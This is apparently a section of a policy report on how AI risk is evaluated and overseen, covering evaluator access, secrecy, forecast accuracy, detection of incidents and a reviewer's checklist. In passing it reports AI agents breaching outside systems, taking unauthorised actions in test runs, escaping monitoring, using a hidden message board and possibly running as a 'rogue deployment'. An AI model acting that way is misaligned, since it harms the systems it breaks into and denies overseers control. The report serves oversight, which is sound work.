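The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the main shared reference for governments that cannot test models. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The experts reviewed existing research and ran no tests, so they needed no privileged access. The report gives officials common definitions and an assessment of how good the evidence is, but it cannot compel anyone to act. It came out in February 2026, before Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face breach and Astra, so it does not cover the newest models.

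The closest Chinese equivalent to these test programmes comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and Western models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that should stop development or deployment. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most models had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

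The list of dangers and the "cannot rule out" reasoning closely resemble Western practice, which suggests the two sides could compare results. But the tests cover models from mid-2025 and are badly out of date. China also requires security reviews of public AI services, though these have focused on restricting what chatbots say, such as politically forbidden content, and much less on weapons or hacking.

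### Independent groups

Independent groups differ mainly in how much they need from developers. Epoch AI mostly works from public benchmarks and released models, so no company can easily shut it out and anyone can check much of its evidence. However, it usually gets access to a model only after its public release.

METR needs private access for much of its work. It measures time horizons, and it also investigated the Hugging Face incident and published its findings in August. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals, which also requires access to the models' written reasoning. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, and Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial. Publishing is especially difficult for biosecurity groups because a detailed account of where novices failed could help others succeed.

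None of these groups can require a developer to cooperate. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time, and an evaluator that knows this may soften its criticism without being asked. Long-term agreements with clear publication rights reduce that pressure.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set out the terms.

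| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each group |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

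These assessors can look for evidence that testing a finished model can't provide, even with full access to its public version. They might read incident records, ask staff why nobody acted on a warning, or check which training rewards made an agent overstep its instructions.

Anthropic's terms look better for METR, because an assessor with employee-like access can follow an unexpected lead, while one with a fixed scope may have to ask permission. If a group had agreed to study only OpenAI's monitoring software, for example, it might not be free to investigate a training run the software never covered. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four groups have different skills, so one may catch what another misses. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, study how models work internally.

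The redaction terms matter most when a report is embarrassing. Suppose an assessor finds that agents escaped monitoring in three of ten trials by using a particular tool. Removing the tool's name would protect the company while it fixes the problem, but removing "three of ten" would protect only its reputation. The terms "narrow" and "confidential" don't specify which of these a company may remove, and a company can call almost any internal number confidential. Assessors should at least be free to say how much the company removed and whether the cuts changed their conclusions.

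OpenAI's ability to "request" a delay raises a similar problem, unless the assessor can refuse. A month's delay to fix a security hole is reasonable, but delaying a warning about a model by a month could mean publishing it after the model is released.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but lack the examiners' power. Examiners act for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR has only the access and authority that Anthropic agreed to give it.

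### Secret or public assessment?

The strongest security argument for classifying tests is that publishing the questions would inflate scores and ruin the tests. Attackers may also learn a method from a realistic hacking task, and a foreign government may learn from a detailed result which American systems a model can break. Even Budd, who wants CAISI's reports back, agrees that the NSA's expertise is critical.

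Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems gives attackers a valuable target. And when a result is classified, a hospital won't learn from it that its servers need fixing unless somebody passes the warning on.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to how the order divides the work. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. The order is a little more balanced than this suggests, since several agencies develop the tests and the director must consult others. But consulting them is not a check on the director, who can ignore their objections.

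The criticism matters because evidence about the same model can conflict. Readers could weigh Irregular's results against OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra only because OpenAI published both. Under a classified process, one official could settle such a conflict without the public learning that it existed.

Liu proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or parts of MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. This would be a clear but incomplete improvement. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Adding an assessor approved by Congress or by another department would help.

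Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, who get powerful models before the public does. At present, a regional hospital or small water company cannot tell whether it qualifies. If the government and developers choose only large firms they already know, the organisations with the weakest defences may get the least time to prepare.

The choice between secret and public also differs for each part of an assessment.

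| Part of the assessment | Danger in publishing it | Benefit of publishing it | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | High, since models and attackers can learn from them | Outsiders could check their quality | Keep them secret, but show them to cleared outside experts |
| The threshold, described in words | Low | Developers and customers know what the label means | Publish |
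| A model's overall result | Moderate, while defenders are unprepared | Defenders know how urgent the danger is | Publish, after a short delay if necessary |
| Who decided, and whether assessors disagreed | Low | Others can hold officials responsible | Publish |

UK AISI already publishes many of its test results while withholding dangerous details. The American government could do the same without revealing any exploits. It has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but those reasons don't explain why the public cannot read the framework itself.

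## Checking whether the tracking works

The catastrophe that a tracking programme exists to prevent has not happened, so even a reviewer with full access cannot count how many the programme has stopped. The reviewer has to rely on evidence from smaller events, such as forecasts that come due, break-ins by AI agents, and alerts that may or may not reach the right person.

### What a quiet record proves

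Suppose a developer has tracked threats for three years without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the yearly rate = 3 / years observed

After three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate is still about one a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but three years is too short a period to establish that. Ten quiet years would lower the bound to 0.3 a year. Biosecurity experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at about 0.3% a year, and it would take 1,000 quiet years to lower the bound that far.

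The rule also assumes a constant rate of catastrophes, although AI models keep improving. The absence of catastrophes in 2024 is weak evidence about models released in 2026. If only the last six months involved models as capable as today's, the bound for those models is six catastrophes a year.

A record with no failures is stronger evidence when there were more chances to fail. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In the British institute's hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If developers retrained the models and another 122 runs produced no such actions, the bound would be about 2.5%. That would be good evidence of improvement, unless the models had recognised the test.

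### The epidemic forecasts

A threat model implies predictions, which its developers can write down with dates and check later. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates assuming each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, and for some of these, assuming safeguards were also in place.

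| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers checked this capability because the experts had linked it to a much higher risk. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, more than five years earlier than expected. A developer that had relied on the forecast would have planned its safeguards too late.

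Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating how many novices with AI would succeed in the Active Site trial. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that virologists made the worst predictions, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill is more useful here than knowledge of virology. Because the two errors went in opposite directions, a programme should forecast test scores and practical uplift separately.

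Nobody can score the 1.5% estimate directly, but a later survey gives a rough check on it. After o3 had met the condition, the institute asked the 77 people forecasting the Active Site trial about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results, so the fivefold increase had not appeared. The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had different members and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

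The epidemic study is therefore a poor guide to the level of risk. It is more useful for comparing safeguards, because the same experts estimated the risk with and without them, and some of their errors would affect both figures.

### Later forecasts with known outcomes

Several later forecasts of general and cyber capability now have results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked 67 forecasters about actual harm.

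| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking puzzles), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI raises its CBRN rating to High in 2025 | 30% chance | Happened | Epoch AI |
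| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| A state's AI-enabled attack disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026 | 4% chance | Did not happen | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

Forecasters predicted scores on general benchmarks fairly well but underestimated progress in hacking. Some thought developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny.

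The CBRN result is harder to interpret. The forecasters had given a 30% chance that OpenAI would make a certain decision, which it then made as a precaution. The outcome shows that the forecasters underestimated how soon OpenAI would act, but it doesn't establish that the dangerous ability existed.

The infrastructure forecast is also weak evidence, though it came out right. Even if the true chance had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of no attack. A reviewer needs many such forecasts to check whether events given a 4% chance happen about 4% of the time. The outcome also depended on someone noticing and reporting the use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI.

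A programme should also compare its forecasts with a simple trend line. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Short-term accuracy was unrelated to forecasters' views on long-term risks, so a good record of predicting benchmark results doesn't validate an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

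One prediction about harm will be easy to check soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid.

### Epoch AI's review of the claims about Mythos

A reviewer can also test a developer's claims against public evidence. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

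Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The sceptics had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The jump in the ability to exploit flaws was therefore real, though its size is uncertain.

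No suitable benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, saw little benefit from Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But the maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI scanners, so there may have been few flaws left to find, and the result may not apply to ordinary software.

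Epoch concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear. Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and identifying which flaws are serious, which would save defenders time. A fairer test would give an older model the same budget and code, and reviewers would check each finding without knowing which model produced it.

### Planted cases and detection times

Forecasts test whether a programme understands the threat. To test whether it would notice an attack, a reviewer can plant fake cases, such as an agent trying to reach the internet, without telling the staff on duty. If the staff catch all of 20 planted cases, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the same 3/n rule. The reviewer also needs to count false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would catch all 20 too.

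Replaying a past incident takes less work, but it is an easier test to pass. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given warning of the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after learning what had happened. A harder test would use incidents that the system's designers had not seen.

Two teams can also search the same records independently. Suppose the first finds 30 cases and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The first team found 60% of the second team's cases, which suggests that its 30 cases are about 60% of the total, or about 50. Together the teams found 38, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. If some cases are hard for both teams to find, the true number is higher.

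The incidents of 2026 show how much detection times vary.

| Incident | Time until the responsible organisation noticed | How it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| British institute's hacking challenge | 3 days | General security monitoring |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | At least 4 days after the victim disclosed it | A security alert about credentials |
| OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | A search of old records |
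| Anthropic's fourth breach, from January | More than 5 months | Staff preparing material for METR |

An average of such figures would be too optimistic, because it includes only the incidents that someone has found. An average for 2026 calculated that December, for example, would omit a January breach that staff don't discover until 2027. Reviewers should ask for the date of every incident and compare periods only after allowing each the same time for discovery.

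### Whether findings change decisions

A programme that predicts and detects well is still useless if nobody acts on its findings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. The epidemic study did better on this point by estimating the effect of specific safeguards.

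In the clearest recent example of a finding that changed decisions, OpenAI paused some work and accepted costly monitoring because it suspected that Astra had reached Critical.

A plan can reasonably stay the same after a finding. To distinguish this from ignoring the finding, decision-makers can write down before a test which results would delay a release. A reviewer can then check whether they followed those criteria.

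### Common failures

Programmes tend to track what is easy to measure. The benchmarks in Epoch's index mostly measure the ability to build exploits, and only one explicitly measures defence. A reviewer can find such gaps by listing the steps of a threat model and writing the relevant test beside each one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing tests by their importance to society and not only by their technical novelty.

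A static threat model also becomes obsolete as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Capability measurements can go out of date even sooner. In November 2025, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) adds that two newer models then exceeded both trends, and that one of them completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

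ExploitBench went out of date just as quickly. In June 2026 Epoch described it as unsaturated, and in September OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A reviewer can spot outdated tracking by comparing revision dates with the dates of major model releases and incidents.

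When a company moves a threshold, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model would have crossed the old one. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating to High. Nobody could score this forecast because OpenAI had removed the category. Companies can avoid this problem by keeping every version of their framework and judging at least one new model by both the old and the new rules.

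Even if the detector works, an alarm can fail when no one is responsible for acting on it. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, which staff had first noticed in May. A reviewer can test for this failure by planting an alert and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the activity.

Finally, companies judge themselves, a problem that outside review can partly remedy. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the resulting conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A company's own assessment deserves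 less trust if no outsider has been free to reach an unwelcome conclusion like this one.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Document or record to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the forecasts come true? | Dated forecasts with probabilities and outcomes | The record includes only successes |
| Do the tests cover the main obstacles to an attack? | The threat model, with a test beside each step | The hardest step has no test |
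| Is the threat model current? | Its revision history, beside a list of incidents and model releases | Nobody revised it after a major incident |
| Can the tests still detect progress? | Recent scores and the plan for replacing old tests | The best models score near the maximum |
| Does detection work? | Results for planted cases, including false alarms | The detector's designers wrote all the cases |
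| How fast is detection? | An incident log with dates for the event, its discovery and the first action | The company gives only an average |
| Who must respond to an alarm? | The on-call list and a sample of closed alerts | Some alerts have no named owner |
| Do findings change decisions? | Release criteria written before testing, and minutes of the decision | Staff chose the criteria after seeing the results |
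| Have the thresholds moved? | Every version of the framework, with reasons for each change | The company loosened a rule just before a model reached it |
| Can outsiders disagree? | The evaluators' contracts, full reports and lists of redactions | The company can block publication |
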